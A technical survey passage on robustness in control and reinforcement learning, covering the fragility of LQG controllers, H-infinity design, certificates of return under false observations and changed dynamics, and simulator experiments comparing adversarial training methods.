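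Reinforcement learning can produce equally fragile controllers. Venkataraman and Seiler (2018), in *Recovering Robustness in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, ran a policy search on a version of Doyle's example with 0.1-second time steps. The search improved 30,000 random initial policies by gradient ascent, without using the structure of the LQG solution. The best policy had a cost about 8% above the optimum and was stable only for actuator gains between 0.9633 and 1.0109. They calculated the rewards and gradients exactly, so sampling error did not cause this fragility.

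Venkataraman and Seiler report that training with more process noise makes the margins in this example even smaller. They increased the margins by randomly varying the actuator gain during training, within ranges from ±10% to ±40%. Wider ranges produced larger margins but lower rewards under the nominal model.

They also trained policies for a simplified flexible aircraft. Over 25 runs, the costs all fell between 0.0075 and 0.0085, close to the optimum of 0.0072. But the least robust policy was guaranteed to tolerate an increase in actuator gain of only about 1.3%, and the most robust one about 31%. Policies with similar costs can therefore tolerate very different amounts of model error, and testing them in the training simulator would not reveal the difference.

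Fragile systems also take more data to learn. Lee, Tsiamis and colleagues (2026), in *The Fragility of Learning LQG Controllers*, studied how far a controller learned from N recorded trajectories must fall short of the best one. For large N, the worst-case excess cost among systems close to the one under study is at least

Tr(H F⁻¹)/(4N).

The matrix H measures how quickly the cost rises when the controller is designed for slightly wrong parameters, and F, the Fisher information, measures how much information each trajectory provides about those parameters. In their variant of Doyle's example, the unknown parameter is the actuator gain. They set the sensor noise and the control penalty to the same value, r, and found that as r shrinks, H grows in proportion to r^(−3/2) while F approaches a constant. When r is a hundred times smaller, reaching the same excess cost therefore takes about a thousand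 times as much data.

The bound covers any method that turns the recorded data into a fixed linear controller, even if that controller has memory. Lee and colleagues point out that history stacking, the common practice of giving a policy its last few observations, therefore cannot avoid the problem.

### Recovering the lost margins

*Robustness with observers* (Doyle and Stein, 1979) described a repair now known as loop-transfer recovery. The designer tunes the filter as if there were extra process noise at the point where the actuator acts. As this fictitious noise increases, the loop's response approaches that of a loop whose controller uses the exact state.

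The tolerated range of m depends heavily on where the noise is assumed to enter. In Doyle's example, w enters both equations. If the designer instead designs the filter for noise of the same intensity, 9,600, that enters only the second equation, where the actuator acts, the range widens from 0.9902–1.0001 to about 0.26–1.06. Raising the intensity of this fictitious noise to 23 million widens the range to about 0.06–1.48. The extra noise that Venkataraman and Seiler considered entered both variables in nearly equal proportions, so it did not have this effect.

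These wider margins protect against a dynamics error but increase exposure to an observation error. Between the two settings, the filter's correction to x₂ rises from 113 to 4,900 times the difference between the reading and its prediction, so sensor noise affects the controls much more. The method also requires the system to be square, with as many measurements as controls, and minimum phase, according to lecture notes from the University of Pisa (2021). The second condition excludes systems that first respond in the wrong direction, such as an aircraft that briefly loses height when the pilot commands a climb.

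### An opponent who controls both the wind and the sensor

H-infinity control handles both errors together. It replaces random noise with an opponent who chooses a disturbance signal w. Part of w pushes the state, and the rest corrupts the reading. A second signal, z, contains what the designer wants to keep small, usually the state and the control effort. The size of a signal is the square root of the sum of its squared values over time. The designer chooses a number γ and looks for a controller that keeps the size of z below γ times the size of w, whatever the opponent does.

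Doyle, Glover, Khargonekar and Francis (1989), in *State-Space Solutions to Standard H2 and H∞ Control Problems*, found the exact conditions under which such a controller exists. They write the system as

ẋ = Ax + B₁w + B₂u,

z = C₁x + D₁₂u,

y = C₂x + D₂₁w.

Under standard assumptions, including separate sources for the process disturbance and the sensor noise, the designer must solve two Riccati equations:

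AᵀX + XA + X(γ⁻²B₁B₁ᵀ − B₂B₂ᵀ)X + C₁ᵀC₁ = 0,

AY + YAᵀ + Y(γ⁻²C₁ᵀC₁ − C₂ᵀC₂)Y + B₁B₁ᵀ = 0.

The control matrix X belongs to the problem in which the controller sees the exact state, and the filter matrix Y belongs to the problem of estimating the state. A suitable controller exists if and only if both equations have stabilising, positive semidefinite solutions and

ρ(XY) < γ²,

where the spectral radius ρ is the largest absolute value of any eigenvalue. This last condition couples the two halves, so solving each half separately is not enough.

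The coupling condition matters in a continuous-time version of the car, where ẋ = u + w₁, y = x + w₂, and z contains x and u. Both equations have the solution X = Y = 1/√(1 − γ⁻²), which exists for every γ above 1. The coupling condition becomes γ²/(γ² − 1) < γ², which requires γ > √2, or about 1.41. A designer who checked only the two equations at γ = 1.2 would therefore miss that no controller can achieve it.

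The opponent's best strategy explains why. The opponent's score is the squared size of z minus γ² times the squared size of w. The guarantee fails if the opponent can reach a positive score with a car that starts at rest in the centre. The opponent pushes the car off centre while falsifying the sensor to read zero, so the controller does nothing. At γ = 1.2, moving the car to an offset of 1 this way lowers the opponent's score by at least 0.80. The opponent can then raise its score by 1.81, even against a controller that sees everything from then on. At γ = 1.5, the hidden move lowers the score by 1.68 and the later gain is only 1.34, so the attack no longer gives a positive score.

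X therefore determines how much an opponent can gain from an offset, and Y determines how easily the opponent can create one without the controller detecting it. An analysis would miss this attack if it considered wind but assumed a perfect sensor, or if it considered estimation errors but ignored how the controller uses the estimate.

The two halves also interact because the H-infinity filter equation contains C₁, so the best way to process the readings depends on which errors the designer cares about. In LQG control, the best filter is the same whatever the cost function. As γ grows without limit, the controller that Doyle and colleagues construct approaches the LQG controller.

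A limit on γ also protects against errors in the model. By the small-gain theorem, the loop stays stable under any stable model error that turns z back into a disturbance with a gain below 1/γ. For the car at γ = 1.5, this bound is 0.67. If the steering acts at m times its nominal strength, the error (m−1)u counts as a push. If the sensor multiplies every offset by 1 + c, it adds a false reading of cx. So the controller tolerates steering between 33% and 167% of its nominal strength and a sensor scale between 0.33 and 1.67, even when both are wrong at once.

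This approach works best when the errors are moderate. If the steering might work in reverse, no fixed gain can stabilise the car in both cases. Kjellqvist and Rantzer (2022), in *Learning-Enabled Robust Control with Noisy Measurements*, handle this problem for a system with one state variable, an unknown steering direction, and worst-case errors in both the dynamics and the sensor. Their controller runs one H-infinity observer for each possible model and scores how well each model fits the readings so far. At each step, it acts as if the best-scoring model were true. For large enough γ, they prove a bound on the effect of all the disturbances, including those that arrive while the controller is still learning the steering direction.

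Such a controller needs to remember only the observers' estimates and scores, along with the latest reading. Its memory therefore grows in proportion to the number of models, rather than exponentially with time as in a general SA-MDP.

The result also depends on what the opponent knows. *H2/H∞ Control for Stochastic Differential Systems with Partial Observation* (Xiao, Yang and Meng, 2026) combines a worst-case limit with a cost averaged over random noise, and recovers a modified separation between estimation and control. But its worst-case disturbance can depend only on the observations that the controller also receives, so the model excludes an opponent who knows the true state, as the adversary in an SA-MDP does.

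### How the idea reached reinforcement learning

Morimoto and Doya (2005), in *Robust Reinforcement Learning*, brought the H-infinity view into reinforcement learning. In the conference version, they jointly train an actor that chooses the control, a disturber that chooses the disturbance, and a critic that estimates the value of each state. The reward includes a term γ²w², which penalizes the disturber for making the disturbance w large. If γ is too small, the problem has no solution, just as in linear theory.

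The method was first tested on a pendulum balancing near its upright position, where the dynamics are almost linear and the Riccati equation gives the correct solution. The learned value function converged to the correct one, and the actor and disturber came close to theirs. In a second test, a controller learned to swing up a 1 kg pendulum with a friction coefficient of 0.01. It still succeeded when the mass was 3 kg and the friction coefficient was 0.3, while a standard reinforcement learning controller failed. Under the original conditions, the standard controller needed fewer swings.

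However, Morimoto and Doya assume that y = x, so the controller sees the exact state and the disturber does not affect the sensor. Their method solves the control half of the H-infinity problem, without a filter or a coupling condition. The later *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning* also treats modelling errors as extra forces on the system. Thus, only the part of H-infinity control that deals with dynamics errors carried over to reinforcement learning.

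### What carries over to neural policies

Tsitsiklis and Athans (1984), in *Guaranteed Robustness Properties of Multivariable Nonlinear Stochastic Optimal Regulators*, prove that optimal controllers for many nonlinear systems have the same gain and phase margins as LQR. The result requires full state measurement, dynamics that are linear in the control, and a quadratic control penalty. A neural policy could have these margins if it were exactly optimal for such a problem. But trained policies are only approximately optimal, and they usually act in discrete steps on incomplete observations, so the theorem doesn't guarantee them these margins.

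Doyle's counterexample applies more directly because LQG control is a special case of reinforcement learning with partial observations. It therefore rules out any general theorem that high reward implies a useful margin. A recurrent policy that infers hidden variables from past observations and actions may also come to depend on the simulator's dynamics, as Doyle's filter and a belief set both do. Engineers can test for this by changing the actuator gain in simulation and recording the values at which the policy fails.

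The exact calculations are harder to transfer to neural networks, which, unlike linear controllers, do not amplify misreadings by the same amount in every state. One way to keep the Riccati equations is to approximate the system by a linear model at its present state and solve them again as the state changes. *High Performance Computing of SDRE models with Discrete Kalman Filtering* (Cai, Li and colleagues, 2026) does this for a simulated F-16 aircraft with twelve state variables. The coupling condition then guarantees performance only for each "frozen" linear model, and does not prove that the aircraft is safe as it moves from one to the next. No comparable exact test is available for general MDPs, so guarantees for them have to rely on looser bounds.

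## Certificates for return when observations and transitions are both wrong

A certificate is a proof that a policy's return stays at or above some bound, or that the policy stays safe, under every error in a stated set. An attack gives an upper bound on the worst-case return. If the strongest attack tried cuts a car's return to 60, the worst case is at most 60, whereas a certificate of 60 means that it is at least 60.

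The return certificates that scale best to neural policies cover only errors in observations. They assume that the environment behaves the same way at test time as it did during sampling.

### Certifying an episode by adding noise

Randomised smoothing comes from image classification, where engineers add random noise to a network's input. *Policy Smoothing for Provably Robust Reinforcement Learning* (Kumar, Levine and Feizi, 2021) extends it to whole episodes. At every step, the agent adds fresh Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to its observation before choosing an action. If the adversary's changes are small compared with the noise, the noisy observations look much the same with and without an attack, so the results cannot differ much either.

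Suppose the agent succeeds with probability at least p when there is noise but no adversary. Kumar and colleagues prove that under attack it succeeds with probability at least

Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − B/σ),

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. The budget B limits the whole episode. It is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all the readings.

For example, suppose σ is 0.2 m and the car stays in its lane in 9,500 of 10,000 noisy drives. With 95% confidence, p is then at least 0.936, so an adversary with a budget of 0.2 m cannot reduce the success rate below 70%. Such an adversary could shift one reading by 0.2 m, or 100 readings by 0.02 m each.

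The proof must account for an adaptive adversary, which can observe the noise at earlier steps and save its budget for a critical moment. This cannot happen when a network classifies a single image. Kumar and colleagues show that, in the worst case, no adaptive adversary can do more damage than one that puts its whole budget into the first coordinate of the first observation. The problem then reduces to comparing two normal distributions whose means are B apart. They also construct an environment and a policy for which the bound is exact, so improving it requires more assumptions about the task.

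In that worst environment, one early change affects every later reward. In many real tasks an early change matters less, so the certificate is too pessimistic. Kumar and colleagues obtained useful bounds for one round of the Atari game Pong, which takes about 100 steps, but not for a full game, which is played to 21 points. The rounds barely affect one another, so lowering the average score takes a budget that grows with the square root of the number of rounds. The agent cannot tolerate noise that grows at the same rate.

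The car has the same problem if, as in the earlier sections, its sensor can be wrong by 0.2 m at every step. Over 100 steps the error budget is 2 m, or ten times σ, and the certified success rate is practically zero. Raising σ to 2 m would make it equal to the budget again, but the car could not stay in its lane with that much noise in its readings.

### From a success rate to a mean return

Kumar and colleagues bound the mean return by applying the theorem separately to each level of return. Suppose every noisy drive earns 0, 50 or 100, with 99% earning at least 50 and 90% earning 100. The mean is then 94.5. With B = σ, and ignoring sampling error, an adversary can lower these two fractions to no less than 90.8% and 61.1%. The mean under attack is therefore at least 50 × 0.908 + 50 × 0.611, or about 76.

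Each certificate is based on 10,000 episodes. On one-round Pong and on Cartpole, where the agent balances a pole on a moving cart, the smoothed agent's certified mean was higher than an undefended agent's score under an actual attack.

*CROP* (2021) offers two alternatives to a bound on the mean. The first bounds a chosen percentile of the return, such as the median. The second smooths each decision separately, works out which actions a false reading could change, and searches the resulting sequences of actions for the lowest total reward. *Reward Certification for Policy Smoothed Reinforcement Learning* (2023) bounds the mean by solving an optimisation problem, without using success rates.

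Smoothing has a cost even when nobody attacks, because the noise itself lowers the return. Wang, Moore and colleagues (2025), in *CAMP in the Odyssey*, therefore train agents specifically for a better certificate. The obstacle is that the certified radius, the largest budget at which the mean return stays above a target, normally comes from a numerical search, which gives training no gradient to follow. They prove that the radius is at least

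σ[Φ⁻¹(p₁) − Φ⁻¹(ξ/r₁)],

where ξ is the target, r₁ is the lowest return among the sampled episodes, and p₁ is a lower bound on the probability of earning at least r₁. If the worst of 10,000 noisy drives earned 80, the car's mean return stays above 40 for any budget up to about 0.44 m. The agent then trains to enlarge an approximation of this radius that they compute one decision at a time. Their method handles agents that learn by deep Q-learning and choose from a finite list of actions. For these, Wang and colleagues report up to twice the certified return of earlier training methods.

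The most recent of these smoothing methods certifies a risk-averse objective instead of the mean. Li, Panda and Xiang (2026), in *Certifying Lower Bounds for Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning under Adversarial State Perturbations*, use the exponential utility

(1/β) log E[exp(βR)], with β below 0,

which is lower than the mean when the return R varies. They first limit how far the adversary can move the distribution of the noisy observations. They then find the lowest utility over all distributions of episodes within that distance of the nominal one.

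For a budget ε on the sum of the absolute changes, the limit in total variation distance is 2Φ(ε/(2σ)) − 1. In the experiment on Lunar Lander, a simulated spacecraft landing, σ is 0.05 and ε ranges up to 1. The limit is already 0.68 at ε = 0.1 and 0.95 at ε = 0.2, and a limit of 1 would allow any distribution. Over most of this range, the certificate can therefore guarantee very little. In CartPole, where σ is 0.2, the limit reaches 0.95 only at ε = 0.8.

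Li and colleagues derive these limits by assuming that the adversary changes only the first observation. For the two kinds of budget they test, the theorem of Kumar and colleagues gives the same limits for an adversary that spreads its budget over the episode.

Policies trained with some risk aversion generally had higher certified bounds, even when the certificate was for the mean return. On Lunar Lander, the bounds rose as the training value of β went from −0.3 to −0.7 and fell at −0.8. A machine-maintenance task suggests why. The best policy repairs the machine once its wear passes a threshold, and risk aversion lowers that threshold. A badly worn machine is then so far past the threshold that a false reading rarely prevents the repair. With too much risk aversion, the agent repairs so early that the repair costs outweigh this benefit.

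### Where the transition probabilities cancel

All these proofs compare the probability of an episode with and without the adversary. Write dₜ for the false shift in the reading at step t, oₜ for the noisy observation, and g for the density of the Gaussian noise. The ratio of the two probabilities is a product over steps of

[P(sₜ₊₁|sₜ,aₜ) / P(sₜ₊₁|sₜ,aₜ)] × [g(oₜ − sₜ − dₜ) / g(oₜ − sₜ)].

The first factor equals 1 only if the numerator and denominator contain the same transition kernel. In that case nobody needs to know the kernel, which is why Kumar and colleagues describe their method as "oblivious to the workings of RL environment". If the engineers sampled on a dry road and the car drives on a wet one, the numerator contains the wet-road kernel and the denominator the dry-road kernel, so the theorem no longer applies.

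The same cancellation appears in Li and colleagues' appendix, and Wang and colleagues use Kumar and colleagues' bound unchanged. The search in *CROP* also depends on the cancellation in practice, because the search must run the environment to find where each changed action leads.

Engineers could collect the noisy episodes in the real environment, but 10,000 real drives are expensive, and the weather may change afterwards. It is cheaper to subtract an allowance for changed dynamics. Suppose each transition distribution may differ from the sampled one by at most η in total variation. The two environments can then be coupled so that a drive of T steps goes identically in both with probability at least (1−η)ᵀ. The success rate under both errors is therefore at least

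Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − B/σ) − [1 − (1−η)ᵀ].

Over a 100-step drive, η = 0.001 lowers the car's certified guarantee from 70% to 60%, and η = 0.01 lowers it to 7%.

As with actions, total variation ignores how small a change is. If the car moves deterministically, even a steady wind that shifts it by a millimetre per step gives η = 1. The allowance is useful only when the transitions are already random enough to hide the change.

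The risk-averse certificate offers another route to a joint guarantee, through the link that Osogami proved between exponential utility and an opponent who pays for changing the probabilities. Suppose U is the certified utility under false observations, and K is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the distributions of episodes under the changed and nominal kernels, with the same adversary present in both. The mean return when both errors occur is then at least

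U − K/|β|.

Li and colleagues mention that exponential utility can be interpreted in terms of model uncertainty, but they use it to express a preference about risk. For their maintenance task, the formula gives modest losses. If a machine in like-new condition wears 20% faster than the model predicts, K grows by about 0.002 for each step the machine spends in that condition. With β = −0.6, each such step lowers the guarantee by about 0.003 in their normalised reward units. In CartPole, however, the transitions are deterministic, so any change in them makes K infinite and the guarantee vacuous.

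### A joint bound on the lost value

A more general bound covers both errors without smoothing. Let rewards lie between 0 and 1 and depend on the state and the action the environment receives. Suppose that in every state, false observations shift the policy's action distribution by at most δ in total variation, and that for every state and action, the transition kernel differs from the nominal one by at most η.

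Let D be the largest loss of value in any state. It has three parts:

- The wrong action distribution costs at most δ/(1−γ), because no action's value can differ from another's by more than 1/(1−γ).
- The wrong kernel costs at most γη/(1−γ), because the value of the next state has the same range and the agent receives it one step later.
- From the next state onwards, the errors continue and cost at most γD.

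So D ≤ (δ + γη)/(1−γ) + γD, and solving for D gives

D ≤ (δ + γη)/(1−γ)².

With γ = 0.9, δ = 0.01 and η = 0.02, the loss is at most 2.8 out of a possible 10. With γ = 0.99, the bound is vacuous once δ + 0.99η reaches 0.01. When only the observations are wrong, the bound's constant is about half that of Zhang and colleagues' bound, but both bounds grow with the square of the horizon.

A coupling argument again does better. The disturbed and undisturbed agents earn the same rewards until the first time that their actions or their next states differ. This gives

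D ≤ 1/(1−γ) − (1−δ)/(1 − γ(1−δ)(1−η)).

| γ | δ | η | Largest possible value | Loss, simple bound | Loss, coupling bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.01 | 0.02 | 10 | 2.8 | 2.2 |
| 0.99 | 0.005 | 0.005 | 100 | 99.5 | 49.9 |
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.02 | 100 | 298 | 74.9 |

As with false observations alone, nobody can improve the coupling bound without knowing how well the agent can recover from a mistake.

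In this bound, the two errors roughly add. In the first row, the coupling bound on the loss is 0.9 for the false observations alone, 1.5 for the changed kernel alone, and 2.2 for both together, slightly less than the sum. An engineer with a separate limit for each error can therefore calculate a limit for both.

### Two safety certificates that fail together

Safety certificates are harder to combine, because they usually give only a yes or a no. Suppose the car has a margin of 1 m on each side. One proof shows that sensor errors alone can move it by at most 0.6 m, and another shows the same for wind, so each certifies the car as safe. Both proofs are correct, but each disturbance can use up more than half of the same margin. If both push the car the same way, it could end up 1.2 m from the centre and outside its lane.

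It would help if every certificate stated how much of the margin it used, since an engineer could then add 0.6 to 0.6 and see that the total exceeds the margin. But even this sum can underestimate the combined effect of two errors. Suppose the sensor is stuck at zero. In still air, a car that starts in the centre never steers and stays there, so this error uses none of the margin. Suppose instead that the sensor works and a steady wind pushes the car 0.1 m to the right per step. The car corrects its offset at each step and is never more than 0.1 m off. With both errors, the sensor still reads zero as the car drifts, so the car never corrects its offset and crosses the edge of its margin on the eleventh step.

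The coupling condition of H-infinity control is meant to detect this kind of combination in linear systems. The joint bound on value also accounts for it correctly, because δ is the largest change in action over all states, including those the car reaches only in wind. When the car is off centre, the stuck sensor changes its action completely, so δ is 1 and the bound gives no guarantee. An engineer who measured δ only on drives in still air would find δ = 0 and miss the danger.

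### Exact answers for small models

When the model is known and has finitely many states, an engineer can compute the worst-case return exactly instead of bounding it loosely. McMahan and colleagues observe that their meta-MDP, which finds the best attack on a fixed policy, also solves the certification problem posed in *CROP*. To certify the car against both errors, the engineer lists the false readings the attacker may show in each state and the distances it may move the car, then solves the meta-MDP to get the worst-case return. The gusts can come before or after the sensor takes its reading.

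The limitation is the size of the meta-MDP, which can have as many situations as the number of states times the number of readings, actions and possible rewards. With 100 offsets, 100 readings, 10 corrections and 2 rewards, this is about 200,000, which a laptop can handle. But the simulated robot Hopper has a state of eleven numbers, and rounding each to just ten values already gives 100 billion states.

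Finding the best policy under both errors is harder than testing a given one. The natural model is a robust POMDP, in which the agent sees only observations and knows only a set that contains the true transition and observation probabilities. In *Imprecise Probabilities Meet Partial Observability*, Bovy, Suilen and colleagues (2024) show that uncertainty about observations needs no separate treatment, because making the observation part of the state turns it into uncertainty about transitions. The SA-MDP is then a special case in which nature knows the true state and may choose any probability distribution over the observations in B(s).

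A robust POMDP is incomplete, however, until it specifies whether the agent or nature moves first. Bovy and colleagues give an example in which the agent chooses between two actions, a and b, and nature chooses a probability p between 0.1 and 0.9. If nature sees the action first, it sets p to 0.1 after a and 0.9 after b, and the agent can guarantee a return of only 30. If nature must choose p first, its best choice is 0.5, and the agent can guarantee 150 by choosing at random. The agent sees the state perfectly in this example, so the difference comes entirely from whether nature sees the action before choosing p, as in the coin game.

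The designer also has to specify how long nature's choices last, which Bovy and colleagues call stickiness. They illustrate it with a delivery drone, where a dented rotor blade causes an unknown drift that stays the same for the whole flight, while wind causes one that changes from step to step. Stickiness doesn't affect the guarantee in a robust MDP with an sa-rectangular set, but it can in a robust POMDP, because the agent remembers past observations and nature can exploit what the agent has seen. In their example, the guarantee is 66⅔ if nature must fix its choices at the start and 65½ if it may change them.

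That gap is tiny, but it means one calculation is no longer exact for both constant and changing errors. With imperfect sensors, a proof must either treat the two cases separately or use the lower value.

Bovy and colleagues prove that when episodes have a fixed number of steps, a best guaranteed value exists and some policy achieves it. It is an open question whether the same holds for discounted problems without a last step. Computing the policy is at least as hard as solving an ordinary POMDP, which is the special case where the set of possible models contains only one.

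### Following every state the car could be in

Reachability analysis works for continuous states. Instead of simulating one drive, it calculates the set of all true states that the errors could lead to at each step. Take the gentler policy that steers back by half the reported offset, with sensor errors and gusts of up to 0.2 m each. If the car is at most r from the centre, then after one step it is at most

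0.5r + 0.1 + 0.2

from the centre. Starting from zero, this limit approaches 0.6 m and never exceeds it. The car therefore stays within its 1 m margin forever, even if both errors are always at their worst. Adding the lowest reward in each set gives a lower bound on the return as well.

The sets are hard to store. A grid with 100 cells per state variable needs a trillion cells for six variables. The alternative that takes the least memory is a box, which records only the lowest and highest value of each variable. But a box doesn't record how the car's correction depends on its offset. A program that treats the two as independent has to include the case where a car 1 m to the right steers further to the right, because some other car in the box would. The limit on the offset then grows from r to 1.5r + 0.3 at every step. It passes 1 m on the third step and reaches 34 m on the tenth, when the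 real car cannot be more than 0.6 m off.

*Certifiably Robust Reinforcement Learning through Model-Based Abstract Interpretation* (Yang, Anderson and Chaudhuri, 2023) makes this kind of calculation for neural policies in an environment whose equations are unknown. Its framework, CAROL, learns a neural model of the environment during training, then uses abstract interpretation, a program-analysis technique that runs a program on sets of values instead of single values.

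At each step, CAROL widens the box of possible true states by ε to cover all the observations the agent might receive. It passes the widened box through the policy to get a box of actions, then passes the original box and the actions through the learned model. It widens the result by ε_E, a bound on the model's error, and adds the lowest possible reward to a running total. The certified return is the average of this total over sampled starting states and noise.

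In a two-step example from the paper, the state starts at 1, the policy's action equals its reading, and the next state and the reward both equal the state plus the action. Without an adversary, the return is 6 on average. If readings may be wrong by 0.5, the lower bound on the return is 4. If the model's next state could also be wrong by 0.1, the second state might be 1.4 instead of 1.5 and the second action 0.9 instead of 1, so the bound falls to 3.8.

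Yang and colleagues intended ε_E to cover the difference between their learned model and the training environment, and they leave disturbances of the model to future work. But the proof uses only the size of the gap between the learned model and the environment where the agent acts. If engineers enlarge ε_E to include the expected difference between the simulator and the real robot, the certificate covers both false observations and changed dynamics. It still holds only if random effects do not depend on the state or action.

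Such certificates are hard to obtain in practice. Yang and colleagues trained policies for four simulated robots with errors of 0.05 or 0.075 in each coordinate of the observation, but certified them with errors of only 1/255 (about 0.004). Even so, the bounds became poor by a horizon of 10 steps on the four-legged Ant and 20 steps on HalfCheetah, while an episode lasts up to 1,000 steps. When they assumed that the learned model was perfect, they could certify Walker2d over longer horizons, so allowing for dynamics errors caused part of the difficulty on that robot.

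The policies performed much better under attack than these bounds suggest. With the full training error, the Ant policy's return averaged 5,362 over whole episodes, compared with 406 for the same learning algorithm without the robustness penalty. On HalfCheetah the returns were 3,962 and 2,315. The true worst-case return lies somewhere between the bound and the return under attack, because the attack may not find the worst case and boxes can make it look worse than it is.

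The limit ε_E held with probability 0.9 for each prediction, so the guaranteed probability that ten predictions in a row all stay within it is only 0.9¹⁰, or 35%. The theorem of Yang and colleagues accounts for this by subtracting a further term that grows with the horizon, but they plot the certified values without that term. Choosing ε_E to hold with higher probability would make the term smaller and the boxes larger.

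In *Post-Hoc Robustness for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Herremans, Anwar and Mercelis (2026) also consider errors of limited size around a learned model's predictions, but they assume correct observations. Their agent plans while an imaginary adversary shifts each predicted state in the direction that lowers its value most. This improved performance on Hopper and a simulated arm when physical parameters such as mass, friction and damping changed. The agent cuts a plan short where the predictions of several learned models diverge. The method gives no lower bound on return because the adversary follows gradients to one bad outcome instead of enclosing all possible outcomes. Herremans and colleagues acknowledge this "lack of formal guarantees".

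### Checking each action before the car takes it

Barrier functions avoid predicting over long horizons by checking safety one step at a time. A barrier function h is positive when the system is safe and zero at the edge of the safe set. If the controller always chooses an action that keeps h from becoming negative, the system stays safe. A barrier can also filter a learned policy, changing an action only when that action fails the check.

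The usual safety check requires the true state. Dean, Taylor and colleagues (2020), in *Guaranteeing Safety of Learned Perception Modules via Measurement-Robust Control Barrier Functions*, replace it with one that allows for measurement error. They also use the new check to calculate how much error a learned perception system can make before safety is lost, and to decide where to collect data for it. They demonstrated the method on a simulated Segway.

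Their guarantee concerns measurement errors, but for the car it is easy to add the wind. Let h be 1 m minus the distance from the centre. If the sensor reads y and may be wrong by 0.2 m, and a gust may add another 0.2 m, then a correction u is safe when

|y + u| ≤ 1 − 0.2 − 0.2 = 0.6.

The policy may choose any steering correction that would bring the car within 0.6 m of the centre, as calculated from the sensor reading. With errors of 0.6 m each, the right-hand side is −0.2, so no correction passes the check. The joint calculation therefore shows a conflict that does not appear in the two separate certificates.

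This check guarantees safety but not a good return, since a car that stops in the middle of its lane also passes. The check also needs a suitable h. For the simplified car, h can depend on the offset alone because the car can correct any safe offset in one step. A real car near the edge may be turning outwards too fast to recover, so h must also account for its heading and speed.

The methods differ in what they guarantee and in what limits their use:

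| Method | Errors covered | Guarantee | Largest demonstration here | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kumar and colleagues | false readings with a limited total size | mean return, with 95% confidence | Atari games with 84 × 84 images | 10,000 noisy episodes |
| McMahan and colleagues | any listed false readings and shifts of the true state | exact worst-case return | 10 × 10 grid | a table of all combinations of state, reading, action and reward |
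| Bovy and colleagues | any set of transition and observation probabilities | best worst-case return over a fixed number of steps | examples with a few states | at least that of solving a POMDP |
| Yang and colleagues | readings within ε and a learned model within ε_E | mean return over a short horizon, with high probability | simulated four-legged robot | passing boxes through two networks at every step |
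| Dean and colleagues | measurement errors of limited size | staying in a safe set | simulated Segway | finding a barrier function, and a check at every step |

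## Simulator experiments: does training against one error help with the other?

In a simulator, experimenters can train a policy against one kind of error, test it against the other, and measure the return. A complete study would test every combination of training error and testing error. Most experiments cover only a few combinations, and they use different tasks and baselines, so readers have to infer the pattern from separate studies.

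### Moving the traffic or only faking it

The cleanest comparison is still in *Improving Robustness of Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2021). Schott, Hajri and Lamprier trained simulated drivers in light traffic on a four-lane highway and tested them in traffic twice as dense. Each driver observes its own speed and its position across the road, and the relative positions and speeds of the nearest vehicles. It earns reward for driving fast, and the episode ends if it crashes.

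Every agent began with a million steps of ordinary training. Some then trained for two million more steps under an attack computed from their own networks. An agent of this type has an actor network, which chooses actions, and a critic network, which estimates the value of the present situation. With x for the list of observed numbers and V for the critic's estimate, the critic attack replaces x with

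x′ = x − ε ∇V(x)/‖∇V(x)‖.

This moves the numbers a distance ε in the direction that lowers the estimated value fastest. The actor attack moves them in the direction that makes the agent's preferred action less likely.

Each attack came in two versions. In the observation version, the agent saw x′ while the real traffic stayed where it was. In the state version, the simulator moved the other vehicles until x′ was true. Both versions change the same numbers by the same amount, so they are easier to compare than a sensor error and a force. The results in dense traffic were:

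| | Critic attack | Actor attack |
|---|---|---|
| State version | as good as an agent trained in dense traffic | no improvement |
| Observation version | no improvement | small improvement |

These results are averages over five training seeds, with 200 test episodes per seed. Schott and colleagues tried a range of values of ε, so one unlucky choice does not explain why the observation version of the critic attack failed.

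They attribute the failure to what the agent learns from false alarms. The attack shows it a dangerous scene when the road is safe, nothing bad happens, and the agent learns to treat signs of danger as safe. Suppose it sees a car 5 m ahead. Braking earns 7 in any case, while keeping its speed earns 10 if the road is clear and 0 if the car is real. When every such reading is true, the agent should brake. If the attack fakes nine out of ten of them, keeping its speed earns 9 on average, so the agent learns to do that. In dense traffic nearly all of these readings are true, so an agent that keeps its speed earns close to 0.

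Training against false observations teaches a policy to rely less on its readings, just as a noisy sensor required a lower gain in linear control. In the extreme case, the policy ignores its readings altogether. The agent in this example has learned to rely less on its readings, which is the right response to a bad sensor, but dense traffic requires it to rely on them more.

The actor attacks fit the same account. False observations that change the agent's action sometimes steer it into traffic that really is difficult, and it learns a little from that. The state version of the actor attack puts the agent in situations where it is unsure what to do, but these may be safe. The benefit seems to come from practice in real danger, however the agent gets there.

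In a second game, FlappyBird, a bird flies through gaps between obstacles. The test narrowed the gaps from 150 to 100. Agents trained with the state version of the critic attack did better than agents trained directly on the narrow gaps. Schott and colleagues suspect that the attack works as a curriculum that gradually raises the difficulty.

Dense traffic is, however, a mild dynamics error. The other vehicles follow the same driving rules, and training against an attack that crowds them around the agent exposes it to much of what it meets in the test. A slippery road or weak brakes would have been a harder test. The comparison also uses, for each method, the value of ε that performed best in dense traffic. A designer who cannot see the deployment environment could not choose ε this way. Finally, the experiment does not test whether agents trained on moved traffic cope better with false observations.

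*Robust Gymnasium* (Gu, Shi and colleagues, 2025), a more recent benchmark, also tested an observation-robust method in altered environments. It includes more than sixty tasks in which experimenters can disturb observations, actions or the environment. The method was Zhang and colleagues' ATLA, which alternates between training the agent and training an adversary that disturbs its observations. A simulated robot arm had to open a door whose distance and handle height varied together, or lift an object whose position and colour varied together. ATLA was less robust on these tasks than RSC, a method designed for misleading correlations of this kind.

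That result is weaker evidence than it looks. The variation was present in both training and testing, so ATLA could have learned to handle it, and it was the kind of variation RSC was designed for. The comparison also has no undefended agent, so we can't tell whether ATLA's observation training helped, hurt or made no difference.

### Pushes in training, different bodies at test

The experiments with changed physics go back to *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning* (2017), whose method, RARL, trains a robot against an adversary that pushes it. This training was also meant to help the robot cope with a different mass or friction coefficient, because a modelling error acts like an extra force.

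For mass, the argument is easy to check. If a body of mass m becomes heavier by a fraction δ, and an upward force F acts on it, its vertical acceleration a satisfies (1+δ)ma = F − (1+δ)mg. Rearranging gives

ma = F − mg − δm(a + g).

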